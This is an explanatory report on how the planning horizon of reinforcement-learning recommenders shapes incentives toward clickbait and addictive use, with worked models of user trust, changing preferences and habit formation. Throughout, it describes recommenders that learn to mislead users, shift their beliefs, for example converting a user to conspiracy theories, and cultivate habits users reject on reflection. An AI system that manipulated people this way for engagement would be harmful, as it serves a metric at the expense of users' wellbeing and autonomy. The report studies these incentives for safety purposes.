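# Clickbait, addiction and the planning horizon in reinforcement-learning recommender systems

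## What a recommender is rewarded for and how far ahead it looks

A recommender system is software that selects items, such as videos, posts or products, for a particular user from a stock too large for anyone to browse. The "For You" feeds of TikTok and X are examples. Most recommenders learn from what users did with earlier recommendations. Engagement is the user behaviour that a platform records and rewards its recommender for producing, such as clicks, minutes watched and return visits.

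Training a recommender for engagement can lead it to act in ways that users have reason to dislike. Clickbait, whose title or image promises more than the item delivers, wins clicks that users would not give if they knew what the item contained. Addictive use is use that people on reflection want less of but that past use makes harder to resist, and it brings them back day after day. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, sketched a hypothetical recommender that can discover clickbait as a strategy by looking one step ahead but needs a longer horizon to discover addiction. Lengthening the horizon to prevent clickbait may therefore allow the recommender to discover addiction. Does a longer horizon replace one harm with the other? And do the recommenders now in use look far enough ahead, and learn well enough, for that to happen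 to real users?

### One user and one feed

A woman opens a video app that keeps a record of which clips she has watched and for how long. The app's software picks a clip, she watches forty seconds of it and swipes, and the app adds this to her record before the software picks again. The platform later retrains the software on logs from her and many other people.

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with learning to act from rewards. Afsar, Crump and Far (2021), in *Reinforcement learning based recommender systems*, apply its terms to recommendation. The state is the user's preferences and history with the system. An action is recommending an item. The reward is a number computed from the user's feedback, here perhaps the forty seconds. The policy is the rule that picks an item given the state, and learning means finding the policy with the largest expected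 total reward. This setup is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next.

The platform decides what counts as reward, and nothing in the mathematics requires that reward to reflect whether the woman was glad she spent those forty seconds. Writers in the field tend to overlook this gap. *Large Language Model driven Policy Exploration for Recommender Systems* (2025), for instance, refers to "long-term user engagement/satisfaction" as if the two were the same, and then uses likes and dislikes as the reward.

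Retraining on old logs is more complicated because the new policy has to learn from clips that an earlier version of the software chose. The standard term for this is off-policy learning (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*).

### Adding up future rewards

The horizon, H, is how many steps of reward count when the recommender picks an item. With a horizon of H the software tries to maximise

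r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … + r_(H−1)

where r₀ is the reward from the clip it is about to show. At H = 1 only r₀ remains, and the system is myopic: it picks whichever clip has the highest expected watch time and ignores everything afterwards.

Many systems have no fixed H. They use a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1 by which reward shrinks with each step into the future:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

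At γ = 0 the sum reduces to r₀ and the system is again myopic. As γ approaches 1, distant rewards count nearly as much as present ones. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), the usual rule of thumb for the effective horizon, which is how far ahead rewards still noticeably affect the system's choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) applies the formula to the common setting γ = 0.99 and gets 100 steps, while γ = 0.9 gives 10.

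*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus et al., 2019) treats discounting as equivalent to a hazard, a chance at every step that the process stops. A discount factor of 0.9 then corresponds to a 0.9 probability that the woman on the train keeps the app open after each clip, which means she will watch 10 clips on average.

Rewards beyond the rule-of-thumb horizon still carry some weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more strictly, as the number of steps that covers all but a chosen fraction of the total weight. If that fraction is 5 per cent, the horizons are about three times as long, as the last column shows.

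| γ | 1/(1−γ) | Weight of a reward 10 steps ahead | Weight of a reward 100 steps ahead | Steps that carry 95% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.001 | practically 0 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 299 |

Raising γ, which makes the system look further ahead, can reverse a decision and then reverse it back, even if the rewards stay the same. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example in which one option yields rewards of 0, then 50, then −50, for a discounted value of 50γ − 50γ². Suppose the alternative is an immediate reward of 5, a figure chosen here for illustration. When γ is below about 0.11, the system takes the 5 because the 50 is too far off to matter. Between about 0.11 and 0.89, it goes for the 50. Above about 0.89, it returns to the 5 because the later loss weighs almost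 as much as the gain.

A strategy that takes more steps to produce a reward needs a longer planning horizon. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compared two planning programs on small test problems, one of them built to place extra value on gathering information. At γ = 0.9 the two behaved identically, because discounting shrank later rewards too much for gathering information to be worthwhile. At γ = 0.99 the information-gathering program succeeded more often than the other, by 7 percentage points on a diagnosis task and 22 on another task. These were toy problems with no users, but the difference between two settings that both sound far-sighted is relevant when a platform reports its γ.

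A reported γ also means little without the length of a step. At γ = 0.99, a recommender looks about 100 steps ahead, which is about fifty minutes if each step is a thirty-second clip and more than three months if each step is a day of use.

The choice of γ may reflect mathematical or practical convenience rather than a view of how much the future ought to count. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that γ below 1 keeps the infinite sum of rewards finite and gives strong guarantees that standard solution methods converge. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds that returns far in the future are noisy, and that discounting reduces the noise but biases the objective. An engineer who lowers γ to steady the training also shortens the recommender's planning horizon, perhaps without meaning to.

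### Rankers, bandits and reinforcement learners

A one-step ranker predicts the immediate reward of each candidate clip and shows the one with the highest prediction, without accounting for what happens next.

A bandit algorithm also scores each choice by its immediate reward, but it explores. A plain ranker with a low estimate for a new clip may never show the clip and so never correct the estimate. A bandit shows the clip some of the time to test the estimate, giving up some reward now to make better choices later. However, it doesn't account for the effect of a clip on the person watching. The woman's record may look different tomorrow, and the bandit will respond to the new record, but it gives today's clip no credit or blame for the change.

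A reinforcement learner in the full sense credits a recommendation for what the user does later. If a certain kind of clip tends to precede long sessions a week later, and the planning horizon is at least a week, the learner raises the clip's score today.

These labels describe how a system chooses what to recommend, and they can mislead about its effective horizon. A ranker that picks one clip at a time by predicted watch time for the whole session does no explicit planning, but the number it maximises includes rewards from later steps. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if the platform keeps retraining such a system, its effective horizon may be the longest horizon among the metrics it predicts.

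### Episode length and planning depth

A horizon of H = 10 steps can mean two things, and the system behaves differently under each. H can be the length of an episode, in which case the interaction ends after ten steps and the policy can take into account how many steps remain. H can also be the depth of planning, in which case the interaction continues past ten steps, and at every step the system finds the best ten-step plan, takes its first action and plans again.

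Carroll and colleagues use a system with two actions to show how the readings of H differ. Staying gives a small reward and leaves the state unchanged. Going gives a reward once, and nothing is rewarded after that. Suppose staying gives 1, going gives 2, and H is 10. With ten-step episodes, the best policy stays nine times and goes on the last step, for a total of 11. With replanning, the best plan at every step is to stay nine times and then go, but the system carries out only the first action of each plan, so it stays forever and receives 1 per step. At H = 1, the replanning system goes on the first step, because going gives the larger immediate reward.

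Carroll and colleagues mostly use the episode reading, for simplicity. A live feed is probably closer to the replanning reading, because the software chooses again after every swipe and no step is the last. But training can bring a feed closer to the episode reading if engineers split the logs into sessions and count no reward after a session ends. A harm that appears only at the end of an episode in a model may therefore be absent from a live feed, or may cluster near the point where the training data stop.

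A discount factor behaves like a horizon that moves along with the user. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, points out that geometric discounting (the γ, γ², γ³ pattern) does not produce plans that the system later abandons, whereas other discounting patterns that slide forward with time can. He also notes that for every effective horizon there is some task that needs a longer one. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) turns this into a property of the task: the effective planning window is the smallest number of steps a planner must look ahead to choose as well as one that looks all the way to the end. (Confusingly, the "effective horizon" in that title is a different quantity, which bounds how much experience a learner needs.)

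### A user who changes

An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) has a single, fixed reward function, but people change, partly because of what they watch. Carroll and colleagues model this by giving the user a cognitive state, θ, which covers everything in the person that affects how they respond to an item, including tastes, beliefs, emotions, trust and habits. Their dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP) has the usual states and actions, plus a set of possible cognitive states and a reward function R_θ for each. Its transition rule gives the probabilities of the next state and the next θ, so an action can change the person as well as the situation. The same clip shown in the same situation can then earn different scores from the same user at different times.

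The click at step t comes from the user as they are at that step, so its reward is evaluated with θ_t. A recommender that adds up clicks therefore maximises the sum of R_θt from t = 0 to H − 1, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward.

Their main example is a user named Bob, whom the system can either leave alone or expose to conspiracy theories. At first, Bob scores being left alone at 10 and exposure at −100. Exposure turns him into a believer, who scores further exposure at 100 and being left alone at −100. Over two steps, leaving him alone earns 20 and exposing him twice earns −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, leaving him alone earns 30 and exposing him every time earns 100. From H = 3 onwards, the best policy under real-time reward therefore converts Bob, even though he strongly objects at first.

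A defender of real-time reward can answer that, if the numbers are right, Bob is better off converted. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes the scores of two different Bobs lie on one scale and can be added, and that philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. They also construct a case that is harder for the defender. A user in one cognitive state gives 5 for inaction and 0 for influence, and in another gives 25 for inaction and 20 for influence. The user prefers inaction in both states. Over three steps, steady inaction earns 15, while influencing twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because influence moves the user into the state where every score is higher and keeps them there. This example is more relevant to engagement, because a change that made someone click more on everything would count as a gain, whatever the person thought of it.

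One could include θ in the ordinary state and keep a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues find that this helps little, because on the most natural interpretation it is the same as real-time reward, and on any other, one still has to decide which version of the user should judge.

The recommender needs no explicit representation of θ for any of this. Changes in the user affect later clicks and leave traces in the user's history, so a learner that gets better at predicting later clicks is implicitly modelling those changes. The match with real-time reward is exact only if the history reveals the cognitive state, different users in the same cognitive state change in the same way, and training covers the range of users the system will meet. No platform fully meets these conditions, but Carroll and colleagues expect that incentives to influence users would remain without them and would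 only be harder to analyse.

### Influence compared with what?

Whether a feed influenced someone depends on what would have happened to them otherwise. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, which always takes a "do nothing" action, as the baseline. Under this policy, there is a probability distribution over the natural courses the user's cognitive state could take. A policy influences the user if it produces a different distribution. They define an objective as creating an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal under it influences the user.

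The definition is deliberately wide and covers good influence, such as teaching, as well as bad. It also covers side effects. For example, an objective that rewarded only randomness in the choice of clips would create an influence incentive if random clips happened to change people. Narrower definitions in earlier work would exclude this case because they include only systems that could gain by controlling the user's preferences directly.

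Inaction is harder to define for a recommender than for a robot, because a feed has to show something. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as the inaction policy and concede that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

Researchers measure algorithmic amplification, the extra exposure that a ranking algorithm gives to some kinds of content, against a baseline, commonly a feed in reverse chronological order. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár et al., 2021) used a control group of nearly two million daily active accounts that Twitter had kept on such a feed. But a chronological feed also favors some kinds of content. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2023) compared users' chronological and engagement-based timelines and found that news outlets were much more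 dominant in the chronological one, which was also open to a kind of spam that the engagement ranking kept out.

The baseline can also be contaminated. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compared the two feeds on X using accounts that browsed both, and warns that engagement in one feed may update the platform's model of the user and so affect the other feed. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) had to construct two baselines. One was the share of clips that matched a test account's interests before amplification began, which varied from run to run. The other was fixed across runs, and the study reported the range between the two.

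All four studies compare what appeared on screen, but influence is defined by what happened inside the user, so even with a perfect chronological baseline, researchers would still have to show that the user changed. The choice of baseline can also determine whether a recommender counts as influencing people. Almost any feed that people open every morning has changed their habits compared with having no app, but a new recommender that keeps those habits going has changed nothing compared with last year's. Carroll and colleagues keep the inaction policy as a theoretical tool, and think designers have more reason to be careful about influence where inaction is especially hard to define.

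## Why clickbait pays at once and when it stops paying

### The click comes before the content

A person choosing from a list of videos sees only titles and thumbnails, and the platform logs the click as a reward before the video starts. A ranker trained on clicks therefore learns how strongly each title and thumbnail attracts people, and it learns only as much about the video itself as they reveal.

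Two hypothetical videos cover the same storm. One has an accurate title, and 5 of every 100 people who see it click. The other has a title advertising footage that the video doesn't contain, and 12 of every 100 click. After enough showings, the ranker estimates the click rates at 0.05 and 0.12 and recommends the second video. New users click on it at about the predicted rate, so the next batch of logs supports the same ranking. An engineer who compares the ranker's predictions with the outcomes will find them accurate, because the seven extra clicks per hundred are real and a click log doesn't record which clicks were mistakes.

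This can happen with a horizon of H = 1 and no model of the user's future, as easily in a plain ranker as in a reinforcement learner. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same confusion affects methods that infer people's preferences from their behaviour. These methods generally assume that people choose with full information, so they would infer from the clicks that people prefer clickbait.

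In a feed that plays clips automatically, the first few seconds of a clip can serve as clickbait, since there is no title to click on. They lead the user to expect something, and watch time adds up while the user waits to see it.

### False beliefs and temptations

Someone who clicks on the storm video is wrong about what it contains, but someone who opens a fourth celebrity gossip video at one in the morning may know exactly what is in it and still wish they would go to bed. One way to tell the two cases apart is to ask how many of its extra clicks each video would lose if users knew the content in advance. The storm video would lose most of them, and the gossip video hardly any.

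A click log records clicks on misleading and tempting items identically, and the differences appear only in later behaviour. People who feel misled tend to leave early and may trust the next title less, while people who gave in to temptation may watch to the end and come back the next day. Any method that relies on later behaviour to expose a bad recommendation should therefore work better against misleading items than against tempting ones. Many real titles both mislead and tempt, and some of the models below put the two in one category.

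### Creators who choose their own click rates

Platforms mostly rank titles written by others, such as Airbnb hosts, Amazon sellers and YouTubers, many of whom earn more when more people click. *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation* (Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues, 2023) models what happens when creators adapt to the recommender.

In their "strategic click-bandit", the platform first commits to a learning algorithm, and the creators know which one. Each creator then picks a click rate s between 0 and 1 by deciding how far to oversell the item. The item's value to someone who has clicked, μ, is fixed. In every round the algorithm recommends one item, the user clicks with probability s, and the algorithm gets a noisy reading of μ only if the user clicks. Creators want as many clicks as possible. The platform wants clicks too, but it also wants the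 click rate to match the value. One of the utility functions that Kleine Buening and colleagues use for the platform is

u(s, μ) = sμ − λ(s − μ)²

where λ is the weight on the mismatch. This function is highest at s = (1 + 1/(2λ))μ, slightly above the item's value, so the platform actually wants a little salesmanship. With λ = 5 and an item worth 0.8, the ideal click rate is 0.88.

Clickbait persists even if the platform knows the value of every item from the start and always recommends the best one. The creator of the best item gets every recommendation regardless of its title, and so does best by overselling as much as possible and setting s to 1. In the example, this lowers the platform's utility from 0.672 to 0.6 per round. (Kleine Buening and colleagues put this gap at 0.1 or more, but their formula gives 0.072.) The total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

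Suppose the platform also knows the click rates and recommends whichever item gives it the highest utility. The best creator then has less room to oversell, but can still do so until the item is only just preferable to the runner-up. The total loss again grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

Kleine Buening and colleagues' own algorithm, UCB-S, adds the threat of removal. It estimates each item's value and click rate as it runs, and drops an item once the evidence shows that its creator has strayed from the click rate the platform wants. The researchers prove that whenever each creator is doing the best they can given the others' choices, the total loss grows no faster than about the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. No algorithm can do much better in this model.

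The users in this model never learn. They click on an oversold item at the same rate in round 10,000 as in round 1, so a far-sighted recommender has no loss of trust to detect. Creators limit their exaggeration because they could lose recommendations. A longer horizon would reduce exaggeration further only if it led the recommender to demote oversold items enough that their creators lost clicks. Even then, a creator far ahead of the competition might still be able to exaggerate.

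### When the user stops trusting the titles

Users learn from experience, and Carroll and colleagues include this in a small model of clickbait. The user is either trusting or disillusioned, and the recommender can show ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait brings a higher reward than news when the user is trusting, but it leaves the user disillusioned, which lowers later rewards.

To illustrate the effect of the planning horizon, suppose a trusting user gives a reward of 10 for news and 12 for clickbait. A disillusioned user gives 4 for news and 1 for clickbait, and stays disillusioned.

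With H = 1, the recommender shows a trusting user clickbait because it earns 12, while news earns 10. The user is then disillusioned, so the recommender switches to news, which earns 4 at every step, while clickbait would earn 1. Compared with always showing news, it gains 2 once and loses 6 at every later step. If news gradually restored the user's trust, the recommender would return to clickbait as soon as it had.

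With H = 2, the recommender compares two-step plans. Clickbait followed by news yields 16, news twice yields 20, and news followed by clickbait yields 22. The best plan starts with news, so a recommender that replans after every step always shows news. Carroll and colleagues report the same pattern in their model, where a recommender that replans shows a trusting user clickbait at H = 1 and news at any longer horizon.

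If the interaction really ends after a fixed number of steps, clickbait becomes optimal again near the end, because disillusioning the user can no longer reduce later rewards. Over ten steps, the best policy is to show nine news items and then clickbait, for a total reward of 102. Splitting training logs into sessions could have the same effect near the end of each session.

The success of H = 2 under replanning also depends on the system repeatedly postponing clickbait. Suppose disillusionment does very little damage, so that a disillusioned user gives 9.9 for news instead of 4. News followed by clickbait still beats clickbait followed by news, by 22 to 21.9, so at every step the system shows news and plans clickbait for the next step. It therefore shows news forever, even though clickbait followed by nine news items would earn 101.1 over ten steps, compared with 100 for ten news items.

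A discount factor removes this quirk, because postponing the gain makes it smaller. With a discount factor γ, showing news forever beats showing clickbait now when the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is longer than

1 + (immediate gain from clickbait) / (loss per step afterwards)

In the example the gain is 2. The required horizon depends on how much damage the lost trust does.

| Reward for news after trust is lost | Loss per step | γ must exceed | Effective horizon must exceed |
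|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.25 | 1.3 steps |
| 9 | 1 | 0.67 | 3 steps |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 21 steps |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 201 steps |

These figures assume that trust never returns. If it returned after ten steps, a loss of 0.1 per step would total 1. That is less than the gain of 2, so a reward-maximising system would still choose clickbait, however long its planning horizon.

### Chocolate and kale

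In the clickbait model, one bad item changes the user completely. *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues, 2019) describes a more gradual decline. Its model, which the paper calls deliberately stylised, has two kinds of item: "Choc", which is immediately appealing but lowers engagement in the long run, and "Kale", which is less appealing but raises it. The paper describes Choc as often manipulative, provocative or distracting, so the category covers both misleading and tempting items.

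The model keeps a running score p of what the user has seen. Each Kale item changes it to βp + 1 and each Choc item to βp − 1, where β is a number below 1 that makes old items count for less. With β = 0.9, the score can range from −10 to 10. The user's satisfaction follows from the score along an S-shaped curve,

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−τp))

where τ sets how steep the curve is. The engagement from an item is random, with an average of s times the item's appeal. A satisfied user therefore engages more with everything, and at any given level of satisfaction Choc gets more engagement than Kale.

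A recommender with H = 1 always serves Choc. Suppose, again using figures chosen for this report, that the appeal of Choc is 2, the appeal of Kale is 1, β is 0.9 and τ is 0.5. A new user starts at p = 0 with a satisfaction of 0.5, and the first Choc item yields an average reward of 1. After five Choc items, satisfaction has fallen to 0.11 and the next one yields an average of 0.23. The recommender keeps serving Choc because Kale would always yield half as much.

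The table gives approximate long-run results for different mixtures, treating the score as steady at its average.

| Share of Choc | Satisfaction | Engagement per item |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| One in four | 0.92 | 1.16 |
| One in two | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Three in four | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| All | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The best of these mixtures contains a good deal of Choc. Once the user is nearly as satisfied as they can be, another Kale item adds almost nothing to their satisfaction, and the platform can serve Choc and let satisfaction fall somewhat. Mladenov and colleagues calculated the long-term value of each item in their version and also found that Kale is the better choice below a certain level of satisfaction and Choc is better above it. A recommender that follows this rule serves Choc until satisfaction drops below that level, then Kale until it recovers.

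So in this example, a longer horizon makes low-quality items less frequent but doesn't eliminate them. Whether any remain depends on how much extra engagement they bring. Choc would disappear from the best policy only if its appeal exceeded Kale's by less than roughly a tenth. A user's preference for seeing no Choc affects the policy only if it reduces their engagement.

### Users who leave

A disappointed user may also close the app. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) models a platform that maximises discounted revenue from a user who may leave. Every item brings some revenue and raises or lowers the user's overall satisfaction, and a more satisfied user is more likely to be there at the next step. Once the user has left, the platform can't show them anything, and "friction" reduces their chance of returning, to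 zero if the friction is complete.

Calvano and colleagues work out the platform's best policy when more satisfying items bring proportionally less revenue and the user's chance of staying changes in jumps at certain levels of satisfaction. The platform either brings the user to one of those levels and holds them there, or serves the most profitable content indefinitely and lets satisfaction fall without limit. In the first case, it provides only enough satisfaction to keep the user at that level, since any more would reduce revenue without improving their chance of staying.

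How much a platform loses when users leave depends on whether they come back. Suppose a user brings in 1 per visit and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Without friction, raising the user's chance of turning up at each step from 60 to 99 per cent raises their value to the platform from 6.4 to 9.9. With complete friction, where a user who leaves never returns, the same change raises it from 2.2 to 9.2, a gain about twice as large. Calvano and colleagues construct a case in which higher friction for this reason leads the platform to provide a better experience, even though it earns less overall.

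The platform's horizon also shortens when users may leave. Calvano and colleagues prove that the platform's problem is equivalent to one in which the user cannot leave and the discount factor changes with the user's satisfaction. With complete friction and γ = 0.9, the effective horizon is about nine visits for a user with a 99 per cent chance of staying and about two for a user with a 60 per cent chance. A platform therefore gains least from avoiding clickbait with users it has already disappointed, much as the ten-step recommender gains nothing from avoiding it at the last step.

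### What a longer horizon needs in order to work

All of these models of changing users assume that bad recommendations eventually reduce the reward that the recommender maximises. A longer planning horizon discourages clickbait only if that assumption holds. Carroll and colleagues accordingly limit their claim to influence whose long-term harm eventually lowers the reward. If someone resents misleading titles but clicks as often as before, perhaps because the alternatives are no better, the reward does not fall, and even an infinite horizon won't steer the recommender away from such titles. The same is true if they blame the channel that made the video and keep using the platform.

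The loss also has to arrive within the planning horizon. Mladenov and colleagues estimate that a recommendation policy's effect on the user's underlying state can develop over as many as 10,000 to 100,000 steps. By the 1/(1−γ) rule, a horizon that long requires a γ of about 0.9999 to 0.99999. With a γ of 0.99, the horizon is only 100 steps, so the system would account for a user who is disillusioned after one bad video but might miss one who becomes slightly more cynical every week.

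Finally, the training process has to connect the loss with the recommendations that caused it. A user who gives up on an app in June may have seen several thousand items since April. Mladenov and colleagues note that differences in immediate reward are often much larger than the long-term effect of any single recommendation, and noise in people's behaviour hides that effect further. The description of a talk at QCon SF, a software conference, on using reinforcement learning to retain users also lists noisy attribution and proving causality among the major challenges. It describes the choice of horizon as a trade-off. A longer horizon captures more of the delayed harm, but also more of everything else that happened to the user in the meantime.

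### Did YouTube test the cure?

Carroll and colleagues give YouTube as a real example. They write that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and in an appendix they add that it successfully tested the hypothesis that a longer horizon would remove clickbait. For both claims they cite a recorded March 2019 talk on reinforcement learning at YouTube by Minmin Chen, a Google researcher. They give no figures and don't describe the test, so readers can't tell from the paper whether YouTube measured the amount of clickbait or only engagement. Engagement can rise under a longer horizon for many reasons, and in the Choc-Kale model it rises even though a fair amount of Choc remains.

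In another Google talk from the same year, *Reinforcement Learning in Recommender Systems*, Boutilier announced a large-scale experiment with YouTube using SlateQ, a method that makes it practical to apply reinforcement learning to whole sets of recommended items. The abstract presents SlateQ as a way of scaling up to commercial systems and doesn't mention clickbait.

YouTube's better-known move against clickbait was to change the reward from clicks to watch time in 2012. Facebook later used the time people spent on external links for a similar purpose. Such a change can work at H = 1. Suppose that people who click on the misleading storm video leave after 20 seconds on average, and those who click on the accurate one stay for 120. Per showing, the misleading video yields 0.12 × 20 = 2.4 seconds of watch time and the accurate one 0.05 × 120 = 6 seconds. A ranker that predicts watch time will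 rank the accurate video higher without accounting for later rewards, because disappointed viewers leaving early now lowers the immediate reward.

A system that moves from clicks to session watch time changes both what it counts and how far ahead it looks, so a later drop in clickbait wouldn't show which change was responsible. A clean test of the horizon would keep the reward the same, vary only γ or H, and count misleading items directly. Carroll and colleagues' account is reasonable evidence that YouTube had clickbait in mind when it experimented with longer horizons, but weak evidence that the longer horizon reduced clickbait.

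Watch time penalises videos that people abandon, but tempting videos that people watch to the end still score well, as do videos that delay the promised footage until the last minute.

### Side effect or incentive?

Carroll and colleagues say that a one-step recommender can have an incentive to influence users through clickbait. One could object that "incentive" is the wrong word. With H = 1, the recommender collects its reward before the user becomes disillusioned, so it gains nothing from the disillusionment, which is a side effect of getting the click.

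The narrower kind of definition, which leaves out side effects, supports the objection. Everitt and colleagues (2021) use the term "instrumental control incentive", and Carroll and colleagues' test for it is roughly whether the system could do better than its best policy if it could also set the user's state independently. A one-step recommender has no such incentive over the user's trust after the click, because trust at the next step doesn't affect the reward at the current step.

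Carroll and colleagues count side effects because removing a system's direct incentive to change people may not make it safe. Some earlier researchers tried to remove that incentive by training systems in a way that hid any gain from changing people. Their approach assumes that accidental changes are mostly harmless, a property that Farquhar and colleagues (2022) formalised as "stability". But Farquhar and colleagues also showed, with a simulated recommender as one example, that many real settings don't appear to have this property. Clickbait illustrates the problem, because the trusting user gets it when H = 1, a setting that hides the user's future from the recommender about as thoroughly as possible.

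The objection is also weaker than it looks, because it addresses the user's disillusionment but overlooks the false belief that led to the click. The user forms an expectation after seeing the title and before clicking, and the recommender would get more reward if it could raise that expectation. If a model includes the moment before the click in the step, the recommender has an incentive at H = 1 to control what the user believes, even under the narrower definition. Carroll and colleagues' model evaluates each reward using the user's state at the start of the step, so it doesn't represent this moment.

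A longer horizon also reverses which definition finds an incentive. A replanning recommender with H = 2 shows only news. Carroll and colleagues count news as inaction, so on their definition the recommender neither influences the user nor has an incentive to. On the narrower definition it does have an incentive to control the user's trust, because it would get more clicks if it could show clickbait and then restore the trust at will. It leaves the trust unchanged only because it can't do this and trust brings in later clicks. By the same calculation, it would change the user if some change brought in more later clicks than it gave up to make that change.

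## Why building a habit pays only over a longer horizon

Use is addictive when past use makes it harder to resist and the person, on reflection, wants less of it. Suppose two people each watch cooking videos for two hours a night. One would happily plan the same two hours for next week, while the other decides every morning to stop after twenty minutes and fails every evening. Their watch-time logs may be identical, but only the second person's viewing could be addictive. Earlier runs make it hard for a keen jogger to skip one, but the jogger is glad of that and so meets only the first condition. Someone who stays up late for one irresistible video and regrets it meets only the second, because no habit made the video hard to resist.

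*Recommended Selves* (2026) applies the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example of the unwilling addict, who is moved to act by a desire he rejects. It argues that a recommender using only behavioural signals can't tell unwilling users from willing ones. It also cites the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, who concluded from an experiment that people use more digital media than they would have chosen in advance. That gives "on reflection" a practical meaning, since researchers can ask people what they would choose for next week or let them set a limit.

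Clinicians define addiction more strictly than people do in everyday speech. *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies* (Eken, Solak and colleagues, 2026) describes behavioural addictions as persistent engagement despite harm, with weakened control. The two main diagnostic manuals, DSM-5-TR and ICD-11, both recognise gambling disorder. ICD-11 also recognises gaming disorder, which DSM-5-TR lists only as a condition for further study. Neither recognises excessive social media use as a disorder, although many researchers study it. A feed could therefore cause much addictive use in the everyday sense without giving anyone a diagnosable disorder.

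### The stock of past use

The standard economic model of addiction comes from *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988). The model represents past consumption as a stock that builds up with use and fades with time. A person is potentially addicted to something if consuming more of it now leads them to consume more of it later. This definition covers religion and jogging as well as cigarettes. An addiction is harmful if the stock lowers the person's wellbeing or earnings.

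Harmful addictions combine reinforcement, where past use increases later use, with tolerance, where the same amount of use satisfies less than it once did. The two can occur together. Suppose a new user rates an evening without the app at 10 and an evening with it at 11. After a year of heavy use, the user rates an evening without it at 4 and an evening with it at 8. An evening with the app is worse than it used to be, but the gain from opening it has grown from 1 to 4. The user therefore opens it more often, which raises the platform's engagement figures even though the user is worse off.

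In Becker and Murphy's model, a person is potentially addicted when

(σ + 2δ) × A > B

where σ is the person's impatience, δ is the rate at which the stock fades, A is how much the stock adds to the appeal of further use, and B, for a harmful good, is how quickly the damage from each extra unit of stock mounts. Greater impatience makes the left side larger. Someone who ignores the future altogether is potentially addicted whenever A is above zero. So a short-sighted user is easier to hook, whereas a recommender has to be far-sighted to gain from hooking anyone at a cost to today's engagement.

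Becker and Murphy's theory is controversial because it calls addicts "rational", meaning that they foresee the consequences and carry out one consistent plan. Critics such as the philosopher Jon Elster and the economist Thomas Schelling describe something closer to a struggle, in which a person joins Alcoholics Anonymous or enrols in a stop-smoking course to restrain the self who will want a drink or a cigarette tomorrow. Nobody in the model would need to do that, because tomorrow's self would follow the plan anyway. Becker and Murphy answer a related complaint, that their theory makes addicts happy, by arguing that divorce, bereavement and other stress often drive people into addiction, and that such people would be unhappier still without it. This doesn't explain why addicts would seek to restrain themselves.

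Becker and Murphy also point out that cigarette consumption per head in the United States fell by 34 per cent in the eleven years after the Surgeon General's first report on smoking in 1964, and conclude that smokers can't have been ignoring the future. The fall is evidence against complete short-sightedness, but it doesn't rule out failed self-control, because a smoker who foresees the harm and struggles to act on it would also cut down somewhat. Smith and Tasnádi (2005), in *A Theory of Natural Addiction*, reviewed biomedical research on opiates in the mammalian brain and found support both for Becker and Murphy's link between past and present use and for the importance of cues, attention and self-control.

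Reinforcement raises engagement whoever is right, so the disagreement hardly matters for the platform's revenue. It matters a great deal for the user, because without failed self-control there would be little reason to call the extra use a harm. The calculations below therefore keep the stock but do not assume that users are following their own best plan.

### What a stronger habit is worth to the recommender

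Let S be the strength of a user's habit. At each step some of it fades and new use adds to it:

S(t+1) = (1 − δ)S(t) + use

Suppose each unit of S adds α to engagement. One more unit of use today raises the stock by 1 at the next step, by 1 − δ at the one after, and so on. With a discount factor γ, the extra engagement is worth

αγ + αγ²(1 − δ) + αγ³(1 − δ)² + … = αγ / (1 − γ(1 − δ))

This sum ignores that the extra use caused by the habit strengthens the habit further. Replacing 1 − δ with 1 − δ + α accounts for this. The table uses the illustrative values α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, which are not estimates from any platform.

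| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Future engagement from one more unit of use today | The same, if later use also feeds the habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.45 | 0.83 |

A one-step learner gives the habit no weight. The habit's value rises as the system plans further ahead, and the feedback matters most for systems with the longest horizons. If α were larger than δ, the habit would grow without limit, much like the addictions in Becker and Murphy's model whose intensity keeps increasing.

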